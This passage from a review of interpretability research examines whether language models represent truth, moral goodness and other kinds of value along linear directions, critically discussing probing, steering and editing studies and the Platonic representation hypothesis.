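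The study shows that a useful truth direction exists well before training ends. Qian and colleagues computed one from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the assistant built from the finished model. This raised a score combining truthfulness and informativeness from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for a direction computed from AmberChat itself. Because the earlier direction worked so well in the later model, the truth direction evidently changed little in the second half of pretraining.

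### Readable before it can be steered

A concept may be readable long before steering with it works. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) gave checkpoints of an open model called CrystalCoder a little training in following instructions, then added emotion directions to them and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output. Adding the anger direction had no noticeable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through pretraining, when its effect rose sharply. Earlier checkpoints could already express anger when prompted to.

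Steering worked earlier in training for anger and fear than for sadness, surprise and disgust. Directions for factual and commonsense knowledge showed a similar delay, so steering can start working late for both values and facts. Adding the knowledge directions lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones.

Part of the delay may come from the method. The researchers used the same steering strength at every checkpoint. If the activations changed in size during training, as Reblitz-Richardson's noise results suggest they can, the same push would have been larger relative to the activations at some checkpoints than at others. The researchers also took each direction from the main axis of variation between contrasting prompts, so they would have found a poor direction for any concept that was readable from the activations but not yet prominent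 in them.

### Learning that comes and goes

A model's behaviour sometimes reverts after its onset. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether checkpoints of OLMo3, a later OLMo family, track what is true or only what sounds true. The prompt contained claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance switched back and forth during training, with some later checkpoints falling back on what sounded true.

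Sentiment showed the same instability. When the examples in the prompt called good reviews negative and bad reviews positive, some checkpoints followed the examples and others went back to the usual labels. In an arithmetic test with a tempting but wrong pattern in the answers, OLMo3-32B's score fell from 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens to 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, then rose to 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

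Scores on ordinary sentiment, mathematics and knowledge tests stayed stable, so general noise doesn't explain the swings. One extra training step barely changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one dominates.

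These tests measure only the model's answers, so a truth direction could persist in the activations while the model temporarily stops using it. Probing the same checkpoints would show whether this happens. Until someone does that, a few widely spaced checkpoints give only a rough estimate of when a representation of either truth or sentiment first appears.

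## Is moral goodness represented apart from other kinds of good?

Language models separate moral goodness from grammatical correctness and monetary value less cleanly than people do. Their directions for different moral concerns are distinct but share a component, and in many models the morality of a sentence affects how the model rates its grammar or the price of an object in it. The evidence fits several related directions better than a single good–bad axis. Researchers haven't yet shown that the shared component is moral and not just emotional.

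### Six moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B. Each probe separates sentences about one foundation, such as loyalty, from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. At layer 7, the cosines between the six probes' directions ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority), with a mean of 0.26. The two non-moral comparisons described earlier are reference points for this mean.

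| Six concepts | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | A matched set for each concept | 0.26 |
| Sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number, topic | A matched set for each concept | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One set of 40 for all of them | 0.53 |

The last row matters because using the same neutral sentences for every concept can by itself create an overlap this large. Suppose the sentences for six unrelated concepts have average activations a₁ to a₆, the neutral sentences have average activation n, and all seven vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each concept's direction is its own average minus n. The dot product of any two directions is n·n = 1 and each direction has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2, even though the concepts share only the neutral sentences. If each concept has its own neutral average at right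 angles to all the other averages, the cosine falls to 0.

Each of the six moral probes used its own neutral sentences, so their overlap, a cosine of 0.26, must come from the moral sentences or from something correlated with them. That much overlap would have been unremarkable if the probes had shared neutral sentences.

### How much the six directions share

The mean cosine also determines how much of the directions lies along a common axis. Take k directions of length 1 and suppose that every pair has the same cosine c. The common axis runs along their sum, which has a squared length of k[1 + (k − 1)c]. Squaring each direction's position along this axis and adding up the results gives 1 + (k − 1)c. The total squared length of the directions is k, so the share along the common axis, their first principal component, is

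[1 + (k − 1)c] / k.

With k = 6 and c = 0.26, this is (1 + 1.30) / 6, or about 0.38. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.379. Each of the other five axes gets (1 − 0.26) / 6, or about 0.12. If the cosine were 0, all six axes would get 0.17, and if it were 0.53, the common axis would get 0.61.

The common axis is therefore about three times as strong as any other, but more than 60 per cent of the directions' squared length lies outside it. The 0.38 follows from the cosine, so it isn't a second piece of evidence for a shared component. The six directions span five dimensions after their mean is subtracted, but six random directions would too, so this isn't further evidence either.

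### What the comparison leaves open

Moral statements also tend to be emotional. Of the six non-moral concepts, only sentiment has much to do with emotion, so the comparison can't show whether the moral directions have morality in common or just emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control as a matched set of emotional but non-moral texts. These might describe a bereavement or a win at cards, each paired with a neutral sentence. If the directions from these texts lay along the axis that the moral directions share, that axis would represent general valence or emotional intensity rather than morality.

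The non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, also have little to do with each other, whereas care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern. One would therefore expect the moral directions to overlap more. Directions for six sports or six kinds of weather might overlap just as much, and comparing them with the moral directions would show whether morality is unusual. The probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones rather than good acts from bad ones, so even a purely moral common axis might represent only that a text concerns morality.

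The samples are small, and all the models come from Ai2. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement in OLMo-2 7B with 30 short scenes that psychologists had written and validated. The mean cosine ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 across layers. But this replication compared all six foundations with one shared neutral set, the same setup that gave 0.53 for non-moral concepts. It therefore adds little evidence of a specifically moral component.

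### Early in training, and at 7 billion parameters

The overlap forms early in training. The mean cosine, averaged over layers 6 to 15 of OLMo-2 1B, rose from 0.06 before training to 0.18 at step 1,000, 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000. It then fell slowly to 0.29 at step 36,000 and is about 0.26 in the finished model. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model first learning what moral concepts have in common and then gradually distinguishing them.

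The slow fall supports this interpretation better than the early rise does. The probes' accuracy improved from 0.73 at step 1,000 to 0.97 at step 5,000. Noise in two directions moves their cosine towards zero, so part of the early rise may come from better probes rather than a change in the model.

Model size made little difference. At the same relative depth, the mean cosine was 0.262 in the 1B model and 0.240 in the 7B model, a smaller gap than the variation between layers of either model. Neither model grouped the foundations as Moral Foundations Theory predicts, but this test was very weak. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

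### Dilemmas

If a model represents care and authority along two directions, it might represent a conflict between them as a combination of those directions. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used 300 dilemmas written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma about care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony.

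Each type of dilemma involved two foundations, and a probe for each type gave a direction. At the best layer, an average of 0.118 of that direction's squared length lay in the plane of the dilemma's two foundations, compared with 0.044 for planes of foundations the dilemma didn't involve and about 0.001 for random directions. The two foundations usually contributed about equally. The 7B model had a similar pattern, with 0.090 for the dilemma's own plane and 0.032 for the other planes.

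Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88 per cent represents the conflict, such as the tension between two duties. But much of it could reflect differences in style, since the dilemmas read like stories and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. Noise could also explain much of it, because each probe had only 16 training pairs and almost all random error falls outside any given plane.

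An overlap of 12 per cent may even be high. In the 7B model, two directions for the same foundation, one from the study's own sentences and one from the psychologists' scenes, had a cosine of at most 0.21, or an overlap of about 4 per cent of squared length, though the method for finding the directions was different.

### Rules and consequences

People can condemn an act because it breaks a rule or because of its results. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for directions that distinguish these two kinds of moral reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question about a scenario either cited a rule or asked about the outcomes for those involved. The correct verdict was "acceptable" for half the questions of each type.

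In Qwen, one direction correlated at 0.90 with the type of question and 0.03 with the verdict. Another correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the type of question. Results were similar in the other two models. Shi takes this as evidence that models represent the type of moral reasoning separately from the verdict.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the 720 examples used to train the probes. A probe with 3,584 weights can fit almost any labeling of 720 examples. Since the verdicts are balanced across question types, a probe that fits one will have almost no correlation with the other, whatever the model represents.

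The probes were also perfect on held-out questions, but so was a classifier that only counted words, because the questions followed the same templates. On 32 questions with new wording, the activation probe was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a hand-written list of keywords. Random guessing would match or beat the probe's score about one time in five.

Steering gives somewhat better support. Adding the question-type direction changed the model's verdicts about 2.3 times as much as adding a random direction. Shi also wrote ten scenarios in which the rule and the outcome call for opposite verdicts. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from four to seven, while the number for the outcome questions stayed at eight. Removing the direction had no selective effect, so the model doesn't depend on it.

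Shi claims only that models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, not that they have internalised two kinds of moral reasoning. Even this claim needs a larger test with new wording. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show an effect of scale.

### When morality affects grammar and price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya tested whether about 30 models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of good. They wrote four versions each of 17 sentences about acts ranging from very wrong to very admirable, adding more grammatical errors in each version, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 described the same acts with an object of varying price in the background. For example, someone donates a kidney and notices that the nurse is wearing either a $25 Casio or a far more expensive watch.

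People's ratings of sentences for morality and for grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, with an average of 41 people rating each sentence. The correlation was significantly higher in eleven models, reaching 0.48 in Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, this model gave −3.77 for grammar to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water, despite the small grammatical mistake.

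Morality affected price ratings in 19 models, including two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. However, no commercial model confused morality with grammar. The 2025 version of the study covered only morality and grammar.

Moral value mostly influenced the ratings of grammar and price, rather than the reverse. In the models for which Cho and colleagues give detailed figures, moral ratings correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with people's moral ratings and hardly depended on grammar or price. However, the 68 sentences in each set describe only 17 acts, and the significance tests treat the sentences as independent, so they overstate how certain the weaker effects are.

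### Does size reduce the confusion?

Across all the models, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the strength of the effect (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Models from the same family tended to be alike, which suggests that training matters more than size.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether general pleasantness could explain the effect. They wrote sentences about morally neutral events that were pleasant or unpleasant, such as stepping out into the first warm day after winter or finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. The table gives the correlations between models' ratings. In the two morality columns, "n.s." marks a correlation that wasn't significant. In the pleasantness column, correlations of 0.21 or less weren't significant, and the dash means there is no result.

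| Model | Morality and grammar | Morality and price | Pleasantness and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | n.s. | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | n.s. | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | n.s. | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 235B | n.s. | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
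| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | n.s. | – |

Pleasantness had a weaker effect on grammar ratings than morality did in all 11 affected models, with a mean correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.37. General valence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that morality affects grammar ratings.

In the smallest Qwen and Gemma 3 models, pleasantness affected the results for price about as much as morality did. In the larger Qwen and Gemma 3 models, the effect of pleasantness mostly disappeared, while that of morality usually remained. These larger models therefore seem better at separating an object's price from the pleasantness of the scene, but not from the morality of the act. In Gemma 2, however, both effects were stronger in the larger model.

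The confusion also depends on the prompt. When the affected models reasoned step by step before giving a rating, the link between morality and grammar disappeared in all 11, and the link between morality and price remained in only 4 of the 19. Adding a few example ratings to the prompt usually did not remove the confusion and sometimes made it stronger.

### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues then looked for the confusion in the activations. They computed a moral direction as the difference between the mean activations for 48 admirable acts and 48 wrong ones, and computed directions for grammar and price the same way. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. Closed models' activations aren't available, but the correlation was 0.80 in an OpenAI embedding model.

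The relation between moral goodness and price changed with depth. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was positive in an early layer but −0.80 at layer 17, where sentences about better acts scored as cheaper. A single good–bad axis throughout the network wouldn't produce this reversal.

To test whether the moral direction causes the confusion, the researchers changed each activation's position along it. Ordinary ablation subtracts that position once, which didn't reliably change even the moral ratings, so they subtracted it twice. In the earlier worked example, one subtraction took the point (5, 6) from a score of 38 to 0. A second moves it to (−7.16, −3.12), which scores −38.

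In Qwen2.5 7B, this reversal raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also moved closer to people's, and Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar improvements. But on a separate set of scenarios, Qwen's agreement with human moral ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

The improvement is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings. It isn't clear why reversing the direction works better than removing it. Other directions may carry the same moral information, and the reversed part could cancel some of it.

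### The search for a general good–bad axis

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. Three dimensions captured much of the variation in their ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same dimensions in the embedding tables of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

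One study used 28 scales and made a direction for each from ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel". The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across the scales, compared with about 11 per cent if the scales were unrelated. The good–bad scale had the highest loading on the first component at each model size.

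These overlaps affected the models' answers. For example, moving the word "winter" towards "beautiful" also made a model more likely to associate it with "kind". The size of these side effects was proportional to the cosine between the two directions.

This is good evidence for a general evaluative dimension in word meanings, even in a 1B model. But the embedding table covers only single tokens out of context, so it can't show how a model represents the value of a whole act or situation. The result also depends on the choice of scales. If many of them have a clearly better end, as kind–cruel does, evaluation is likely to be the first component.

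Lu and colleagues looked for a general axis in models making judgements. They gave Qwen2.5-14B statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the first principal component of the activations at the last token of the prompt. It accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's support for the statements. Adding this direction also made the model rate news headlines as more positive. It changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

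A second axis came from the model's judgements of positive and negative words. The same words' positions on the two axes had a correlation of 0.96, but the axes themselves had a similarity of only 0.56. The two figures are compatible because the words fall into two well-separated groups, and any axis that separates the groups will give highly correlated positions.

Across eight models, the similarity between the axes ranged from 0.33 to 0.68. It showed no clear trend with size in the Qwen2.5 family. From 3B to 72B, the values were 0.62, 0.68, 0.56, 0.47 and 0.60.

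The shared part might represent the model's answer rather than goodness, because the model is about to reply at the last token, and "support" and "positive" are both favourable answers. Lu and colleagues partly accept this, since they call their axis a valence and assent axis. To separate the two, researchers could ask the model whether each statement is bad, so that "yes" becomes the unfavourable answer.

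### One axis or several?

A model can have a general axis for good and bad and also represent them in other directions. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) built a valence direction from stories about nine emotions. The direction was almost the same in all sizes of Qwen3, with an average correlation of 0.995, but the average between model families was only 0.585. Removing the direction from Qwen3-4B's activations and retraining a sentiment probe lowered the AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.907, so other directions held nearly all the same information about sentiment.

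Some kinds of good, such as success at a task, are neither moral nor emotional. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B for being on the right track. The direction distinguished text before a criterion was met from text after, with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria that weren't used to construct it. Comparing it with a moral direction in the same model would show whether the model represents succeeding at a task and doing the right thing in related ways.

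Partly overlapping directions for different kinds of good can explain all of these results, while a single axis or fully separate axes can't. The overlap explains why changing the moral direction also improves ratings of grammar and price. Because the overlap is only partial, pleasantness can affect grammar ratings much less than morality does, and the relation between morality and price can reverse between layers. Ying and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about truth. The size of the overlap depends on what researchers compare, since word meanings seem to overlap more than moral foundations do.

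A few results suggest that the overlap shrinks in larger models. Pleasantness affects price ratings less in larger Qwen and Gemma 3 models. Hollowell found that the main axis of emotion accounts for less of the variance in larger Gemma 2 models. The cosine similarity between moral foundations was also slightly lower in OLMo-2 7B than in 1B.

None of these changes is strong evidence alone, and Lu and colleagues' figures show no such trend. The studies also measure different things, from ratings of watches to angles between directions. If the pattern is real, larger models distinguish more kinds of good and bad rather than having a stronger general sense of them.

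## Are value judgements built out of factual knowledge?

Models use facts when they represent how good or bad something is, but there is no good evidence that their value directions are made from factual ones. The most direct test would be to change a fact stored in a model and check whether its moral judgements change too, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Dependence and composition

A value judgement can be derived from facts in two senses. The weaker is dependence, where changing a fact would change the judgement. Ranking a Tide pod below a sour apple, for example, depends on knowing that detergent is poisonous. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), which introduced the ETHICS benchmark, describes this kind of dependence in its claim that predicting moral judgements requires connecting knowledge of the world to values. The stronger sense is composition,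 where the value direction is a weighted sum of factual directions, such as "poisonous" and "painful", and nothing remains of it once those are removed.

A value judgement can depend on facts without being a weighted sum of them. Suppose a judge either frees or jails a prisoner who is either innocent or guilty. Let a be +1 for freeing and −1 for jailing, and let i be +1 for innocent and −1 for guilty. The value judgement is then v = a × i, which is +1 for a good decision and −1 for a bad one. Plotted as (a, i), the good decisions are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the bad ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0), so no weighted sum of a and i can separate them, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model. If a linear probe can read v, the model must have combined the facts in some other way and represented the result along another direction, possibly at right angles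 to both factual ones.

The example also shows why erasing a direction can mislead. If a researcher erases guilt and innocence after the model has computed v, a probe can still read the verdict, but if they are erased earlier, the model can only guess. Erasing them at only one late layer can therefore provide evidence against composition, but not against dependence.

### One method for facts and values

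Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made an early attempt to find many concepts with one method. They looked for truthfulness, probability, utility, morality and power, mostly in the chat versions of LLaMA-2. "Utility" here means how pleasant people find a situation, not what the model itself chooses. The method has three steps:

1. Put each text into a prompt about the concept, ending with words such as "The happiness of the scenario is".
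2. Record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
3. Subtract the activations of paired texts and take the first principal component of the differences.

Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough. The researchers used labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction was which.

The directions were right 92.6 per cent of the time for probability, 90.7 for risk, 85.0 for morality, 81.0 for utility and 72.5 for power. The tests differ in difficulty, so these figures don't rank how well models represent each concept. GPT-3.5 wrote the probability pairs to contrast, for example, a highly likely event with a highly unlikely one, while the utility pairs came from ETHICS and include closer cases.

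The results by model size are more useful. The table shows accuracy on school science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and choosing the more pleasant of two experiences.

| Model | Science | Misconceptions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 56.4% | 53.9% | 79.2% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 66.2% | 49.7% | 80.4% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 77.2% | 64.3% | 79.4% |

This is a rare case of one method applied to both facts and values in the same three models. Accuracy on science rose by 21 points, while accuracy on utility didn't change. Most of the science questions have four options and the utility items have two, so guessing would score about 25 per cent on science and 50 per cent on utility. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, science rose from 42 to 70 and utility stayed between 58 and 61.

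The contrast is weaker than it looks. A larger model has learned more science, which would raise its score even if it represented truth no more clearly. The method also uses only one principal component, and Freire and colleagues found on the same utility task that larger models could score no better with one component but improve with 300. The method can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy rose only from 80.3 per cent at 7B to 83.9 per cent at 70B when the researchers asked the models directly to rate the experiences.

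Zou and colleagues also tested what happens when the user suggests an answer. In the 7B model, this lowered the science score by 14.0 points and the utility score by 11.4. In the 70B model, it lowered science by 17.4 and utility by 5.9, so the utility reading became steadier with size but the science reading didn't. These readings were taken at the last token, where a direction may pick up the answer the model is about to give as well as the concept. When they read the 70B model at the word "happiness" instead, the suggestion lowered the utility score by only 0.5 points.

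### What later work changed

Zou and colleagues concluded that models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that larger models have a better one. Bao and colleagues found some support for a consistent concept in Llama-3.1-8B, where probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU questions. Poulis and colleagues found failures on negated statements in early layers, and Ying and colleagues found failures on sycophantic lies, which narrowed the claim.

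In a 2023 finding that has held up well, logistic regression gave the most accurate direction for utility in the 13B model, but adding or removing that direction hardly changed what the model did. The difference in means did best across all the tests. Marks and Tegmark found much the same for truth, so for both facts and values, the direction that reads a concept most accurately is not necessarily the best one for steering the model.

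### Combining probability and utility into risk

Risk is a natural place to look for a value built from simpler parts, because it depends both on what might happen and on how bad that would be. Zou and colleagues defined the risk of an action as its expected loss:

Risk = Σ p(outcome) × max(0, −U(outcome)).

Suppose an action has a 75 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 1 and a 25 per cent chance of one with utility −2. The good outcome counts as zero, so the risk is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

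For each action, the chat model Vicuna-33B wrote the five most plausible consequences. The researchers scored each consequence with the probability and utility directions from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and put the scores into the formula. They then compared the logarithm of the result with a direct reading from LLaMA's risk direction. The two values were clearly correlated, especially in earlier layers.

The result fits the idea that the model computes risk from probability and utility, but is far from showing that it does, because the researchers did the multiplication themselves. Dangerous actions also tend to have unpleasant consequences, so utility alone might predict the risk reading just as well. Leaving probability out of the formula would test that. A stronger test would be to suppress the probability direction while the model reads the scenario and check whether the risk reading changes.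 Mazeika and colleagues' implicit lotteries also test whether models combine probability and value properly, but they use the models' choices rather than their activations.

### From abstract values to concrete events

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's representation of a value as an idea, such as curiosity, also responds to a story that shows the value, such as one about a curious child. It tested ten values, ranging from patriotism, equality and integrity to satiety and rest, in six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

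For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A model expanded each sentence into a short explanation, and GPT-4o rated every word in the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evoked the value. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations. They applied the probes to new abstract descriptions, accounts of events and written reasoning about decisions. In one account, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, and the word "curiosity" never appears.

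In all six models and for all three kinds of text, probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about other values. So the models represent abstract values and concrete examples of them in partly the same way. But words like "discovered" and "deciphering" are also associated with curiosity in ordinary writing, and without a lexical baseline it is hard to tell how much the probes rely on them. The probes also detect which value a text is about, not whether anything in it is good, so an account of reckless curiosity might score as highly as one of admirable curiosity.

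Zhang and colleagues then added each value's direction to the activations. This changed the models' judgements about events and their choices between two actions, but not their judgements about abstract descriptions, where the average probability of "relevant" stayed near 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors.

A simpler explanation is that the models were already certain about the abstract descriptions. The researchers removed events and decisions on which a model was nearly certain, but most of the abstract descriptions were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "relevant". A probability of 50 per cent rises to 73. For one description at 99 per cent and another at 1, the probabilities become 99.6 and 2.7, so their average rises only from 50 to 51. Steering would therefore seem to have a strong effect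 on the events and almost none on the descriptions, even if it affected the model's representation equally in both. The researchers mention this lack of intermediate cases.

The steering results show that a value direction can affect how a model interprets an event. They don't show that the value was built from facts, because the experiment never changed a fact while holding the rest of the event fixed.

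### Can a truth probe judge a moral claim?

The obvious test is to train a probe only on factual statements and apply it to claims such as "Stealing is wrong". Nobody seems to have done this with general moral claims, but Ying and colleagues ran a similar test and found that probes transfer well between facts and judgements about particular acts.

As with the judge and the prisoner, the probes must respond to how two things fit together, here the act and the verdict. But they may still be detecting agreement with common opinion, as Levinstein and Herrmann feared for factual probes. Testing statements that many people get wrong can settle this for facts, but not for these moral verdicts, because the labels record what people judged to be right and wrong. A probe for "what most people would say here" and a probe for "correct moral verdict" would therefore give the same answers on every item.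 The transfer also doesn't show how a model works out that an act is wrong.

### What happens after erasing one of them?

After Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. Moral verdicts therefore remained readable without factual truth, and vice versa. If the correctness of a moral verdict were only a reading of the factual truth direction, it should have become unreadable when that direction was erased.

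These experiments don't show whether value judgements depend on factual knowledge. The researchers erased the information from activations they had already collected, then gave the result to new probes. The model didn't continue its computation with the altered activations, so the experiment couldn't show whether its moral answers would get worse. The researchers also steered a model with truth directions, but measured only its answers to factual questions. In *Value Entanglement*, reversing the moral direction changed ratings of morality, grammar and price, but the effect on factual answers is unknown. Steering along Lu and colleagues' shared axis affected both kinds of judgement, but that can't show which depends on the other.

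A better experiment would erase one factual distinction in an early layer, such as whether a substance is poisonous, and compare the model's answers to moral questions that depend on that distinction with its answers to moral questions that don't. Erasing a random direction would serve as a control. The reverse experiment would erase a moral direction and test factual questions. If value judgements depend on factual knowledge more than the reverse, the first intervention should impair the model's answers more than the second.

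### Changing a fact

Editing a fact would be an even more direct test, and researchers can already do this to some extent. Zou and colleagues added a direction that made LLaMA-2-Chat-13B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while the model still placed the Louvre in Paris. The remaining step is to edit a morally relevant fact, for example by making a model treat detergent capsules as harmless sweets, and then ask it whether giving one to a child is wrong.

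Existing studies cover the parts of this experiment separately. *CounterMoral* (2026), a benchmark for editing moral judgements, edits them directly. One item changes the judgement attached to "confessing to a mistake" from "accountability" to "self-incrimination", without changing any fact about confessions. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants false facts and uses truth probes to check how deeply a model has absorbed them. On multiple-choice questions, the probes mostly classified the false facts as true, whether the researchers had put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on documents that asserted them. Instructing the model to scrutinise its beliefs weakened this effect more for prompted facts than for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on such documents would therefore be a good way to set up the test.

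A negative result would be hard to interpret without a control. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edits often change the targeted fact but not other facts that follow from it. If an edited model classifies the capsules as sweets but still classifies giving one to a child as wrong, its moral judgement might not depend on the fact, or the edit might not have changed what the model infers from the fact. Researchers would also need to test factual consequences, such as whether a child who swallowed a capsule would need a doctor. If the edit changed those answers but not the moral judgement, that would be evidence that the judgement doesn't depend on the fact.

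The best evidence so far that value judgements depend on factual knowledge comes from changing the prompt. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose of Tylenol in a message, activation along Claude's "terrified" direction changed, which required knowledge of the drug. In Reblitz-Richardson's pairs on moral meaning from context, changing a circumstance also changes the verdict. Both experiments show an evaluation changing with the facts of a case, but neither alters what the model knows.

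### The Platonic representation hypothesis

There is a broader argument that values might follow facts as models grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a cat and the sentence "a cat on a sofa" are both records of the same event. They argue that a network that learns enough from either kind of record should arrive at a similar representation of the event. They expect larger models to converge more, because those models can come closer to the best representation and because few representations work well for many tasks at once.

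Huh and colleagues measured convergence with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common, so two shared neighbours out of ten give 0.2. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

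They also give an idealised proof. One common kind of training brings together the representations of things that occur near each other and separates the rest. In the ideal case, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If two events each occur in 10 per cent of situations and occur together in 2 per cent, the result is log(0.02 / 0.01) = log 2. When each event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for text, so both models learn the same dot products. The proof doesn't cover observations that lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example that no image plainly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

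### How much convergence is there?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the contents of those categories differently. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 with 1,024 images to choose from, and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the other vehicles. In a large one, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The paper also found that agreement improves with better language models, but that this improvement levels off for recent ones.

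The similarity measure can also create apparent convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise just because networks are wider or deeper. After a correction for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

Two papers from November 2026 are more favourable. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that alignment still rises with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions that make models produce particular words or recognise particular objects. A single rotation mostly maps these directions from a language model to a vision model. Adding a rotated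 word direction to one region of an image changed what a vision–language model reported seeing there. Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a similarity score, but it tests object recognition, which is far removed from moral judgement.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their representations were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. Untrained models were more similar than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a standard measure), which means much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. These results are a reason for caution about extending the argument to values. If models agree mainly about what a text contains, they could agree about the facts of a moral case and still evaluate it differently.

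### Converging on a disagreement

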